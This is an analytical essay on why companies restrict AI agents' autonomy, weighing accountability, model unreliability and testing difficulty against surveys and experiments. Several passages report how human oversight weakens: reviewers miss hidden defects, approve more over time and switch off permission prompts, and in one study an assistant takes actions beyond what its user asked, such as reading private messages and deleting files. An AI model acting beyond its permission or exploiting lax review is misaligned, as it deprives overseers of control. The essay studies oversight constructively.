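Zafin defines an intervention as a person having to steer, correct or guide the work, which may exclude routine approvals. If approvals counted, a request that passed all three review points would have at least three interventions, but the median is two. Simple requests may have skipped some reviews, since Zafin adjusts reviews to the risk. But if the definition excludes routine approvals, as it seems to, people looked at the work more than 2.9 times per request.

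A cycle is one pass through the workflow, by the agent or a person, and can contain many model calls, so the 7.8 cycles can't be compared with the ten steps in Pan and colleagues' survey. The negotiation product needed more cycles on average than the pricing product but slightly fewer interventions, which suggests that its agents repeated some work without help. Its median cycle count was lower, however, so a few long requests probably account for the high average.

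All the authors work at Zafin, including its chief technology officer and chief product officer, and the company selected the requests from its own backlog. Developers and their team leaders estimated the headline savings in effort, 38% for the pricing product and 76% for the other. Nobody measured the quality of the resulting code. Daya and colleagues report that all the controls stayed in place, but not how often a reviewer rejected something, so readers cannot tell how many mistakes the reviews caught.

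The 2.9 interventions are weak evidence of the effect of financial regulation, even though Zafin emphasises that its industry demands oversight. People clarify vague requests and correct wrong approaches because the agent needs help, and a company with no regulator would have to do the same. The number of approvals a person had to give on work that was already right would be better evidence, but Zafin doesn't report it.

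## Are agents limited because someone must answer for the result?

Approving an agent's work without changes doesn't correct any mistakes, but the approval may still matter to whoever has to answer for the work. The assurance explanation is that companies limit agents because a person or a firm stays responsible for what an agent does, and a good average score is not enough to justify relying on the agent.

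Suppose an insurer's agent decides 10,000 pre-authorisation requests a year and gets 99% of them right, which may well be better than the nurses did. About 100 patients still get a wrong decision. If one of them complains, the insurer has to explain that decision, and it can't do so by citing the agent's accuracy. Nor can it tell from the score which decisions are wrong, whether the errors fall mostly on patients with rare conditions, or whether next year's requests will resemble the ones in the test. If the supplier updates the model, the score is for a system the insurer no longer uses. A nurse makes mistakes too, but she can give her reasons, and the insurer can retrain her. Until the insurer knows how its agent fails and who would notice, it has good reason to keep requiring a nurse's signature on refusals, even if she rarely changes one.

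If agents are limited because someone must answer for the result, people should limit the same model differently depending on who must answer for its output, even if the model is good. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports something close to this from interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. One developer, whose code was part of a larger system, read and approved every line, because colleagues make decisions that "rely on you knowing exactly how this code works". Another was content to let an agent "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations. But old, interconnected code is also harder for agents than a fresh prototype, so doubts about the model would produce the same pattern.

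Senior leaders say they expect the limits to last. In a survey of American leaders by the consultancy EY, 89% said that built-in human intervention will always be crucial, although 73% believed that agents will one day manage entire business units. Leaders who hold both views seem to want intervention for reasons beyond doubts about agents' competence. Still, it is easy for an executive to agree that people matter, so the 89% figure may be weak evidence.

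As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the European Union's AI Act also calls for human oversight of high-risk systems, including the ability to interpret, override and disregard their outputs. Those duties did not yet apply when practitioners answered the 2025 surveys, so the Act can explain the limits those practitioners put on agents only where firms were preparing for it early.

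### What twelve companies kept out of production

If assurance limits agents, some companies should have agents that work in experiments but nobody is willing to rely on. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) looks for such companies in software engineering, using interviews with 16 practitioners from 12 companies. It rates each company from 0 to 5 by the most advanced practice the company had built into an active workflow.

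| Level | What the company does | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | individuals use tools that the company has not provided | 0 |
| 1 | the company provides assistants, including some light agentic use | 7 |
| 2 | agents handle specific, bounded tasks | 4 |
| 3 | people direct several agents that divide up the work | 1 |
| 4 | agents build complete software from a high-level request | 0 |
| 5 | agents monitor, repair and regenerate software on their own | 0 |

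The agents at level 2 wrote documentation, analysed logs and reviewed code. People could audit all of these outputs, and each output had to pass a human review, a test or another safeguard before the next stage of work. Having a single cloud platform and few old systems helped the company at level 3 run multi-agent workflows for its clients, but people there still had to judge whether the outputs meant the right thing.

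Four companies, two at level 1 and two at level 2, had experiments that went further than their production systems. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues call this difference a "capability-deployment verification gap", which has two parts. "Information asymmetry" means that the agent lacks facts that determine whether its output is appropriate. Those facts may be scattered across different departments' documents or concern a programming language that only the company uses. "Qualification absence" means that the company has no automatic check, usable at scale, that an output does what people intended. Tests and code analysers catch particular faults, but code can pass them all and still be based on a misread requirement. The two problems make each other worse, because an output can't be checked against requirements that nobody has gathered, and gathering them still leaves the output unchecked.

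A safety-regulated company at level 2 gives the clearest support for the assurance explanation. It experimented with a group of agents that broke down possible malfunctions, assessed their severity, and produced a table of requirements. A person was responsible only for the final evaluation and stayed out of the earlier stages to avoid biasing them. The agents therefore had considerable freedom in reaching a conclusion but no authority over it.

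The company could not use this system for safety-related work, which required documented limits on the tool's behavior, because the system varied from run to run. An interviewee explained that in safety-related fields "you need to know what are the bugs or the weaknesses in that tool". A tool that failed rarely but unpredictably might not meet this requirement, even though a worse tool with well-documented faults could.

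Another level 2 company wanted to be able to reproduce past results, so it treated continued access to earlier versions of its models as a matter for its contracts with suppliers. Reproducing an old result helps someone explain what happened, though it doesn't make the next one more accurate.

One safety-regulated company required two evaluators for each code review to reduce errors, according to the study. The rule resembles an accountability measure, but a company that simply distrusted the model's code could have adopted it too.

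The rest of the study fits the assurance explanation less well. Interviewees repeatedly cited four barriers: managing large amounts of context, poor performance on proprietary material, unpredictable behaviour that nobody could qualify, and confidential data. The first two make the agent's work worse. Confidentiality is partly a matter of answering for customers' data, but it also pushes companies towards smaller models that they can run themselves, which lowers quality further. One interviewee thought it unfair to compare agents with developers because "the agents do not have all the information". Five of the seven companies at level 1 reported no experiments beyond that level, so a demand for assurance was not holding any back.

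The evidence is also thin. Each of four large companies had only one interviewee, who may not have known what other departments were doing. The researchers recruited through professional networks and relied on what interviewees told them.

### Regulated firms plan more approvals

Comparing regulated and unregulated firms tests the explanation more directly, since regulated firms have more people to answer to. Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025) reports that 42% of regulated firms planned to add oversight features such as approvals and review controls, compared with 16% of unregulated firms.

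The survey reached 1,837 people, but the comparison covers only the 95 who had agents live in production with real users. Cleanlab doesn't say how many of them worked in regulated firms. Assuming the respondents were a random sample, the true difference would lie between roughly 9 and 43 percentage points if the two groups were about the same size, and between about 3 and 50 if only 19 people were in regulated firms. So the direction of the difference is probably right, but its size is very uncertain.

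Including only agents in production may hide the strongest effect of regulation. A bank that kept its agent out of production because nobody could answer for it would not be among the 95. The regulated firms in the sample all found some way to go live, so they may be less cautious than their industries as a whole.

The question was also about plans, and a firm that already had approvals in August 2025 had no reason to plan them. The 84% of unregulated firms without such plans could therefore include many that already had the controls they wanted. Errors are also more serious in regulated sectors such as finance and healthcare. These higher stakes are part of the assurance explanation too, but the comparison can't show whether the law or the stakes matter more. Cleanlab also sold software for checking AI output, and its chief executive argues in the same report that human feedback is the way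 forward.

In the same survey, 70% of regulated firms rebuilt the software around their agents at least every three months, compared with 41% of unregulated firms. After a rebuild, earlier tests of an agent are out of date because they covered a different system, but a rule that a person must approve each refusal still works. Firms that rebuild often might therefore want more human approvals, though Cleanlab doesn't report whether the firms that rebuild often are the same ones that want more approvals.

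### Builders who rarely put governance first

The main evidence against this explanation comes from people who build agents. Pan and colleagues asked respondents to rank five groups of challenges. Of the 29 with deployed agents who did so, 11 (38%) put technical performance, which includes reliability, first. Five (17%) chose compliance and user trust, and one (3%) chose transparency and governance, which includes who is liable for an agent's decisions. If accountability were the main thing limiting agents, more of their builders should have ranked transparency and governance first.

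The categories somewhat understate the concern because they spread the evidence an accountable person would want across several groups. Tracking models and data so that someone can audit them falls under a group about data, and testing an agent before release falls under one about integration. A developer whose hardest job was assembling evidence for an auditor could reasonably have ranked any of four groups first. Pan and colleagues also warn that a low rank means a problem has lower priority than the others, not that it is solved or unimportant.

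One reply is that the limits already settle who is accountable. If a clinician signs every decision, the clinician answers for it, and the developers can worry about other things. Pan and colleagues make a similar argument about privacy and security, which they think rank low partly because many systems serve employees and have people supervising them.

One objection to this reply is that the same limits also contain the damage from unreliable models, yet reliability still ranked first. But a nurse's signature makes someone answerable, while it doesn't improve a bad draft, which the nurse still has to fix. If the reply is right, compliance and liability should rank higher among teams that are trying to remove the signature. Nobody has published separate rankings for such teams, so the reply is plausible but untested.

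The respondents' jobs may also have affected their answers, since those who stated a role were mostly software and machine learning engineers. If a legal department requires a person to approve every payment, the engineer who builds the approval screen may never think of the rule as a challenge. A compliance officer at the same company would probably describe the project differently. EY's senior leaders put great weight on human intervention, but they answered a different question, so the contrast shows only that the choice of respondent could matter.

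Engineers do mention compliance when they describe their systems in their own words. In the interviews by Pan and colleagues, five of the 20 teams reported that fitting an agent into older systems, with their security and compliance requirements, had limited what it could do or where they could deploy it. That is a larger share than the one in 29, but still a minority, and part of the trouble came from the age of the systems.

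Many companies also seem to deploy agents without waiting for much evidence. Monte Carlo (2026) surveyed 260 engineers, architects and leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, and 64% said their organisation had deployed agents faster than their teams felt fully prepared to support. Monte Carlo sells monitoring software, so it benefits from that answer, and "support" may mean staffing rather than evidence of safety. The figure still makes it hard to believe that assurance usually decides whether an agent goes live. Assurance could still decide how much the agent may do afterwards, since a company in a hurry can release an agent that only writes drafts. The 64% figure doesn't separate those companies from ones that rushed out an agent with broad powers, and only the latter would count strongly against the explanation.

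### Can people check enough to answer for it?

Recent experiments cast doubt on an assumption behind the argument so far, that a person who approves an agent's work has good grounds for doing so.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the built-in checks. The researchers had told participants that those checks covered only basic functions. One task was to total a customer's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants could have found this defect by testing a charge with an equal refund, which should have produced a balance of zero.

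| What happened in the tasks with a hidden defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All tasks with a recorded outcome | 71 |
| The person checked something beyond the required test | 65 |
| The check concerned a risk relevant to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The person recognised the defect | 30 |
| The person fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28 of 71, or 39%. Most checked something, but often by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. In five tasks, the defect was visible in the output and the participant didn't see it.

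The reviewers' confidence is the bigger problem for assurance. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, the reviewer rated their confidence at four or five out of five. An approval shows a manager that the reviewer was satisfied, but in this experiment a reviewer's satisfaction hardly indicated whether the code was good.

Real reviewers might do better. Most participants had intermediate skills, and the seven advanced programmers caught 57% of the defects. One participant said the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort. Success also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a different set of defects could have given a very different average. After participants saw the results of their first three solutions, the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may account for some of that.

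People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct result came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is suggestive at most. If the pattern holds up, better models will make reviewers worse at catching defects, because each correct result gives people a reason to look less closely at the next. Mitchell and colleagues draw on decades of automation research to make a more general version of this argument. They argue that the more a system does, the less practice its overseer gets, and the less prepared the overseer is when the system fails.

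Reviews on public software projects show a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed coding agents' pull requests in 2025. They approved 28% of the pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient in general.

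Better agents may have justified the drop in scrutiny. All of the main agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. They found that approval rose with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the date, which suggests that better agents aren't the whole explanation. But each reviewer's experience increases over time, so a statistical model can't separate the two effects very cleanly. Fewer comments could also mean that reviewers found fewer problems. The study shows that scrutiny fell, but it can't establish whether it fell too far.

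Volume adds to the problem, because agents can produce work faster than people can review it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and points out that it can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners. About a third said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and a fifth approved them by default. One interviewee with three hours left before a deadline planned to test the result without reading any of the code. But 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This selective attention makes sense if reviewers can tell which requests are dangerous, but often they can't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traced 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files partly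 to user review. In 80 of them, users had switched permission requests off, and in 31, the request showed a command without its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script does.

People outside the software industry don't seem to do much better with plainer requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The group that was asked to approve or reject every action still approved 40% of the seven. The rate is partly due to Yan counting a call to the airport to confirm a flight as overreach, though many travellers would welcome it. Of the 34 people in the group, 30 approved the call, and without it the rate falls to 32%. The remaining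 approvals included reading private messages, reading bank transactions and permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants nonetheless reported a high degree of control.

### A name or evidence

A signature can give a patient or a regulator someone to hold responsible even if the signer understood little of the work. Dissanayake and colleagues describe this as keeping formal responsibility without the understanding needed to exercise it. Showing that the work is sound requires a reviewer who catches a known share of the errors.

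The assurance explanation can therefore still account for why companies require approvals, despite the poor results from reviewers. A company may believe that its reviewers are careful, or it may mainly want someone on record as having approved the action. But the results do weaken the case that those approvals justify relying on the agent. In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, the human testers blocked only six that the automatic classifier had let through. Adding a person's approval to the classifier would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%. Real reviewers with something to lose would presumably add more protection, but a company that cares about evidence would want to know how much.

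Requiring two reviewers, as one of the 12 companies does, helps less than it might appear to, because reviewers tend to miss the same defects. If each reviewer caught 39% of hidden defects, as in the Python experiment, two would catch 63% if their misses were unrelated. On the task where only 8% of participants fixed the defect, two independent reviewers would catch it about 15% of the time, compared with about 94% on the easiest task. A second reviewer is therefore least useful for the subtle errors that worry people most. In a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents in *Hedwig* (2026), 13 named subtle bugs that pass review, the most common concern.

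Companies can instead have people review fewer actions, chosen more carefully. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Microsoft's argument that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. Reviewers then have more time for each action, but the company must answer for every action nobody reviewed, and it needs evidence that it selects the right ones for review. Ao and colleagues at Tencent rejected asking for approval only when the model is unsure, partly because they wanted a record of who approved each change.

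People may also be reluctant to give up the decision. Yan let one group set standing rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could have chosen "never", but they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant asked about an action that went beyond the task, they approved it 67% of the time, more often than people who reviewed every action individually. The gap between the groups is uncertain because Yan added some participants to the rule-setting group after random assignment had ended, and its members saw a different set of requests. It is clearer that most of them kept the right to refuse but usually approved the requests.

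## Are agents limited because models are not reliable enough?

A company may require a person's approval simply because the agent still makes too many mistakes, rather than for accountability. The best support for this explanation is arithmetic, since small error rates at each step add up quickly over a long run. The main objection is that real agents correct some of their errors and make many of the others on the same tasks every time.

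### Fifty steps at 98%

Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, mistakes are independent, and any mistake spoils the whole task. A task of *n* steps then succeeds with probability 0.98ⁿ, which is about 82% for ten steps and 36% for fifty.

Now suppose a person checks each block of ten steps and repairs 90% of the blocks that contain errors. Each block ends up correct with probability 0.817 + 0.183 × 0.9 ≈ 0.982, and all five blocks are correct with probability 0.982⁵ ≈ 0.91. The checks raise the success rate from 36% to 91%. Without them, the agent would need to get about 99.8% of its steps right to match that rate.

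This is a good argument for having a reviewer, but not for stopping every ten steps. If the person checks once, after all fifty steps, and still repairs 90% of failures, the run succeeds 0.364 + 0.636 × 0.9 ≈ 94% of the time, slightly more often than with five checks. Checking every five steps gives 91%, the same as checking every ten. In this model, success depends on how well the reviewer repairs mistakes and hardly at all on how often they check.

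Frequent stops therefore need another justification. A reviewer can probably find a mistake more easily in ten steps than in fifty. If the reviewer of a fifty-step run repaired only half of the failures, success would fall to 68%, and shorter runs would be well worth the extra stops. An agent can also do damage or waste hours between checks. But a sandbox limits the damage, which may be why developers are content to review the work of cloud coding agents at the end of a run.

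A 90% repair rate is also optimistic. Participants in the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 39% of the hidden defects. At that rate, five checks would raise the success rate of a fifty-step run to only about 55%.

The 98% is also an assumption, but a plausible one. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) asked 14 models 259 questions each, with a document that contained the answers, and they answered 99.2% correctly. At that rate, all fifty steps would succeed 67% of the time. The test was deliberately easy, and many of an agent's steps, such as deciding which database to search, are harder than finding a fact in a document.

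### Slips and blind spots

Agents recover from some wrong steps. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested models on customer-support requests at a simulated online shop for computer parts. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched for a customer using an email address it had made up. When the search failed, the model found another way to look the customer up. If an agent slipped on 2% of its steps and repaired nine in ten of those slips, 0.2% of its steps would do lasting harm, and it would complete a fifty-step task about 90% of the time with nobody checking.

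An agent needs some sign that something has gone wrong before it can recover. The search for the invented address failed visibly. Another model, Kimi K2 Turbo, was told the date was in September 2025, but when asked for orders from late August, it searched August 2024 and presented the results as 2025. A search of the wrong year can look just like a successful one, so the agent has no reason to try again.

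The assumption that errors are independent matters even more. Suppose the agent still gets 98% of its steps right on average, but all its mistakes fall in one task out of twenty, where it gets 40% of the steps wrong. It will fail nearly all of those tasks and none of the others, so 95% of fifty-step runs will succeed, compared with 36% if errors were independent.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* that real failures bunch this way. They ran each task three times with agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing.

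| Model | Success on one run | Success on all three runs | All three, if failures fell at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 35% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13% |

The last column is the single-run rate cubed. All three models did far better than that because each tended to pass the same tasks and fail the same tasks every time. These are repeated runs rather than steps within a run, so they don't directly test the fifty-step arithmetic. But a team that knows which tasks its agent fails can send those tasks to a person. This supports limiting the agent's range of work more than it supports stopping the agent after ten steps whatever the task.

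Some failures remain hard to predict. In ten runs of each task, an agent using GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time. It solved the remaining tasks, about 42% of the total, in some runs and failed them in others. These tasks could mislead a company most, because an agent could handle one correctly in a pilot and then get it wrong for a customer.

Unclear requests cause part of this inconsistency. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to spell out what counted as success, GPT-5's rate of success on all three runs rose from 45% to 58%, and Claude's from 61% to 67%. The rewriting drew on the scripts that grade the tasks, so an ordinary user could not have supplied all the added detail. Still, some errors that people blame on models may come from vague instructions, which a person who steps in early can clarify.

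Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tried something resembling a workflow. They took three smaller models, removed the randomness from their text generation, and had each reuse one high-level plan for every run of a task. Compared with ordinary runs, success on all three attempts stayed at about 22% for Qwen, and rose from 12.5% to 18.8% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 16.9% for UI-TARS. But removing the randomness alone gave OpenCUA 18.0% and UI-TARS 20.5%, so the plan added little or nothing. The experiment shows that keeping to the same plan doesn't make an agent reliable. It isn't strong evidence against workflows, though, because the models wrote these plans themselves, whereas the developers of an insurance workflow know the business and can put checks between the steps.

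### Right once or right every time

A model's best performance can be far better than what a company can count on. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which ran agents ten times on each of 500 tasks, measures both the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in several attempts and the chance that it succeeds in all of them. When the two are far apart, the agent's results vary a lot from one attempt to the next.

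Even the strongest models sometimes miss easy questions that they answer correctly on other tries. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can answer, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four closely related questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and they solved every family when they had four tries at each question. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure, which requires a model to get all four questions in a family right on all four tries. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score on that measure, 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). One model scored only 18.6%, although it could solve nearly every family with four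 tries.

Rojas (2026) warns in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks if its errors compound. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy per step would fail most tasks of 23 steps or more. But the exam's results suggest that errors aren't independent. The best models got all sixteen answers right 85.8% of the time, while independent errors at 97% accuracy would give only 61%.

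The exam is also of little use for estimating how often a deployed agent makes mistakes. Kelly and colleagues used single questions without tools, and built each family of questions from one that at least one model in their test panel had got wrong. Misread images account for 73% of the wrong answers, a problem that hardly affects an agent reading insurance letters as text. The results do show that a model able to solve every family will still fail some of them on some tries.

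The most thorough measurements of agent reliability come from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing and work with files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and they used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest.

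Accuracy rose a good deal over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. The reliability score combines consistency, robustness to small changes in the task or its surroundings, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs per task, an agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times.

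An agent that fails a task five times out of five is perfectly consistent, so it also scores 1. A better model that solves the task four times out of five scores only 0.36 for consistency, although any company would prefer it. Low consistency in recent models could therefore partly reflect progress on tasks that older models always failed. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that separating reliability from ability involves subjective choices. Their conclusion still matters to a company that has to rely on every run, but newer agents may be more dependable at a given job than older ones.

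They also found that agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. A fixed workflow removes that variation, which makes the process easier to audit even if it doesn't raise the success rate. Recent models' confidence also matches their overall accuracy better than earlier models' did, but on GAIA, recent models are no better at telling which of their answers are wrong. An agent with that weakness is poor at choosing which cases to escalate to a person, so a team that can't rely on it to choose has reason to require review of every case.

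Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring agents to be more reliable the more autonomy they have. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful as an assistant whose work someone reviews, but a poor choice to run alone. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing agents with repeated runs and setting the minimum acceptable results before testing starts. If banks did this and gave agents more freedom as soon as the agents passed, that would be direct evidence that unreliability had limited the agents' autonomy.

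### What 29 builders put first

Pan and colleagues call reliability the top challenge in developing agents. Their main survey evidence is that 11 of 29 builders (37.9%) ranked "core technical performance" first. Besides reliability, that category covers scalability (coping with more users, data and tasks), real-time responsiveness, and limits on computing power, memory and energy, so a builder worried mainly about the cost of serving a million users could have ranked it first. Few respondents reported pressing problems with latency, so speed probably explains little of the result, but there is no way to separate concerns about reliability from concerns about scale and resources.

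The wording of the question weakens the result further. Pan and colleagues describe a ranking of challenges, but they told respondents to sort the categories "from most to least important for ongoing development and production deployment". Something can be important without being a problem. A developer whose agent works well might still put its performance first, because nobody would use an agent that performed badly. The question also didn't mention autonomy, so a respondent could be struggling with reliability without limiting the agent's autonomy because of it.

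With only 29 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the share ranking technical performance first runs from about 20% to 56%, assuming a random sample. If respondents had ranked the five categories at random, each would have come first 20% of the time on average. Technical performance probably did come first more often than chance would predict, but the survey is too small to show by how much.

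The ranking could also understate concern about unreliable agents. Twelve of the 29 respondents chose either data and model integrity or system integration and validation as their top category. These categories include adapting to changes in the data, testing an agent before release and defending it against manipulation, so some of the twelve were probably also worried about agents that behave wrongly.

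The interviews give better evidence, because teams said they set their agents' path in advance and involve experts to make the agents reliable. But two of the 20 teams said off-the-shelf models already met their requirements without extra training. If those two teams still limit their agents' autonomy, model ability is unlikely to be the whole reason.

### The shop for computer parts

Ritchie and colleagues argue that gaps in models' abilities explain the short runs and fixed workflows that Pan and colleagues found. They work at Surge AI, which designed the simulated shop to train and test models. People with customer-support experience wrote its 150 tasks, which range from counting a month's refunds to working out why a customer's processor and motherboard don't fit together. The models could make unlimited tool calls, and a language model graded the results using detailed, human-written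 rubrics.

The best model, GPT-5.2, completed 61% of the tasks in December 2025. GPT-5 completed 57%, and Gemini 3 Pro completed 40%, up from 19% for its predecessor. Ritchie and colleagues read the failures and sorted them into five levels: using tools, planning, adapting when a plan fails, keeping to the facts at hand, and common sense. Weaker models failed mostly at the first two levels. For example, when asked to find customers in the gold loyalty tier, Amazon's Nova 1 Pro searched for a customer whose ID was "gold".

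Stronger models more often failed at common sense, though this is an impression from reading the failures, because Ritchie and colleagues left counting them at each level to future work. When a customer wanted a refund for a package that had just arrived, GPT-5 didn't recognise the request as a return. When another customer wrote that the name on the account "should be set to Sarah Kim", GPT-5 tried to change the name. The researchers say she was only identifying herself, though a human clerk might well have asked what she meant.

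A failure rate of about 40% would justify human review, but companies choose which tasks to give their agents, and few would deploy one that failed that often. The agents in the survey by Pan and colleagues had all reached production or a pilot, so their teams had presumably chosen tasks that the agents could do more reliably. Ritchie and colleagues collected no data from deployments and found the link by comparing their test results with someone else's survey.

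The limits also don't address these failures very well. Misreading a refund request is a single wrong judgment, so stopping the agent after ten steps would not prevent it. A fixed workflow that used the same model to classify the request would probably make the same mistake, though a person who read the classification could catch it. Fixed workflows do prevent planning errors, such as searching for orders before looking up the product's ID, but the strongest models had largely stopped making those. The results therefore support human review for the best models of 2025 and fixed workflows mainly for weaker ones.

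Ritchie and colleagues also report no repeated runs, so their test can't show whether a model that completes 61% of the tasks fails the same 39% every time or a different 39% each day. A company could assign the failed tasks to people if they were always the same ones, but it would have to check everything if they varied. The claim that practitioners limit agents because models are unreliable depends on this difference.

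Some newer models have largely closed the gap in common sense. *EnigmaForge* (2026) tests whether a model can infer an unstated problem from a story, get every fact right and take the required action. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 80.1 out of 100, and did no better when told what the problem was. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 22.0, although it was second-best at recovering the facts, and three models scored below 5. If a lack of common sense were limiting agents, teams using GPT-6 Astra should now give their agents more freedom on vaguely worded requests than teams using Claude Opus 5.5 do.

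### When the newer model broke the agent

Newer models broke the workflows of one team's agent, which helps with software development from beginning to end. Pan and colleagues found the team running old models alongside new ones. If unreliable models cause the limits on agents, better models should loosen them, but for this team upgrades made things worse.

Agents include instructions written for a particular model, so upgrading the model can break them. For example, an instruction added to stop one model from skipping a check might make its successor run the check five times. Pan and colleagues identify only one team that kept old models in service for this reason, so the case shows that upgrades can break agents but not how often they do. Other teams they interviewed avoided training models on their own data, partly because they would have to repeat the work with each new release.

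An upgrade that reduces an agent's mistakes can also make it more dangerous. Suppose an insurer's old model mishandles 10% of cases, and the team has learned to recognize those kinds of case and sends them all to a nurse. A new model mishandles only 5%, but half of those are of kinds that the old model handled well. Until the team discovers this, 2.5% of all cases will go wrong without a nurse seeing them, compared with almost none under the old model. The insurer would be sensible to tighten its checks after the upgrade until it knows where the new model fails.

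This makes the explanation harder to test. Unreliability could still be the cause of limits that remain several months after a new release, because the team may still be learning how the new model behaves or may not have switched to it. The explanation would be much harder to reconcile with limits that lasted for years, through several upgrades that demonstrably made the agent better at its job.

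### After models can work all day

By late 2026, the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If such a task takes 500 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it, an agent must get 99.86% of its steps right to succeed half the time. Models may have become that accurate, but more likely they notice and repair most of their mistakes, often because a test fails. Either way, accumulating errors can no longer explain why a coding agent would have to stop after ten steps. This fits Anthropic's argument that people give models less freedom than the models can handle.

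Accumulating errors may have been a good explanation for the interviewed teams' limits when Pan and colleagues gathered their data in 2025, and those limits may have suited the models of the time. Outside coding, an agent gets fewer signs that it has made a mistake, so a model that can fix its own code may still file a refund request in the wrong place. Success at day-long tasks shows what models can often do, but a company that runs the same process thousands of times also needs to know how often it will go wrong.

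How much the remaining errors matter depends on what they cost. A review is worth paying for when *f* × *r* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *f* is the chance that a piece of work is wrong, *r* is the share of errors that a reviewer repairs, *L* is the cost of an error that gets through, and *c* is the cost of a review. With the 18% failure rate of a ten-step block, a 90% repair rate and a $5 review, this is true when an error costs more than about $30. If a better model cuts the failure rate to 1%, that threshold rises to about $560.

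On this reasoning, as models improve, companies should first remove reviewers from work where mistakes cost little, such as telling customers where their parcels are, and keep them longest where mistakes cost a lot, such as refusing a patient's scan. The assurance explanation also predicts tight limits where mistakes cost a lot, so a nurse reviewing every refusal fits both explanations. Their predictions differ when the agent becomes extremely reliable. At one error in 10,000 cases, the $5 review saves money only if an error costs more than about $56,000. An insurer that cared only about reliability would then drop the nurse from most refusals, while one that needed a person to answer for each refusal would keep her.

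The calculation needs a trustworthy estimate of *f*, and an agent's score on someone else's benchmark doesn't provide one. The insurer would have to measure errors on its own cases, including the rare ones, and measure them again after each upgrade.

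## Are agents limited because their work is hard to test?

To measure its agent's error rate, an insurer needs cases whose correct decisions someone has already worked out. Most teams may find this too slow and expensive and have a person review the agent's work instead. If so, some agents are already reliable enough to be given more autonomy, but their teams can't show it.

### What 31 builders ticked

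In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 74% of builders used human evaluation, and respondents could select more than one method. The paper sorts the methods that gave the 31 respondents confidence in their agents' output into four groups. The counts below are calculated from its percentages.

| Group | Examples from the questionnaire | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | expert review, checking citations by hand, red teaming | 23 | 74% |
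| Models | LLM-as-a-judge, critique models, comparing several answers | 16 | 52% |
| Rules | grammar and syntax checks, rules for a particular field | 13 | 42% |
| Cross-referencing | automatic fact checks against trusted sources | 12 | 39% |

The paper's abstract says that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", which is a stronger claim than the survey question supports. A team that reads twenty answers a month and grades ten thousand automatically would still count towards the 74%. On average, respondents used evaluation methods from two of the four groups.

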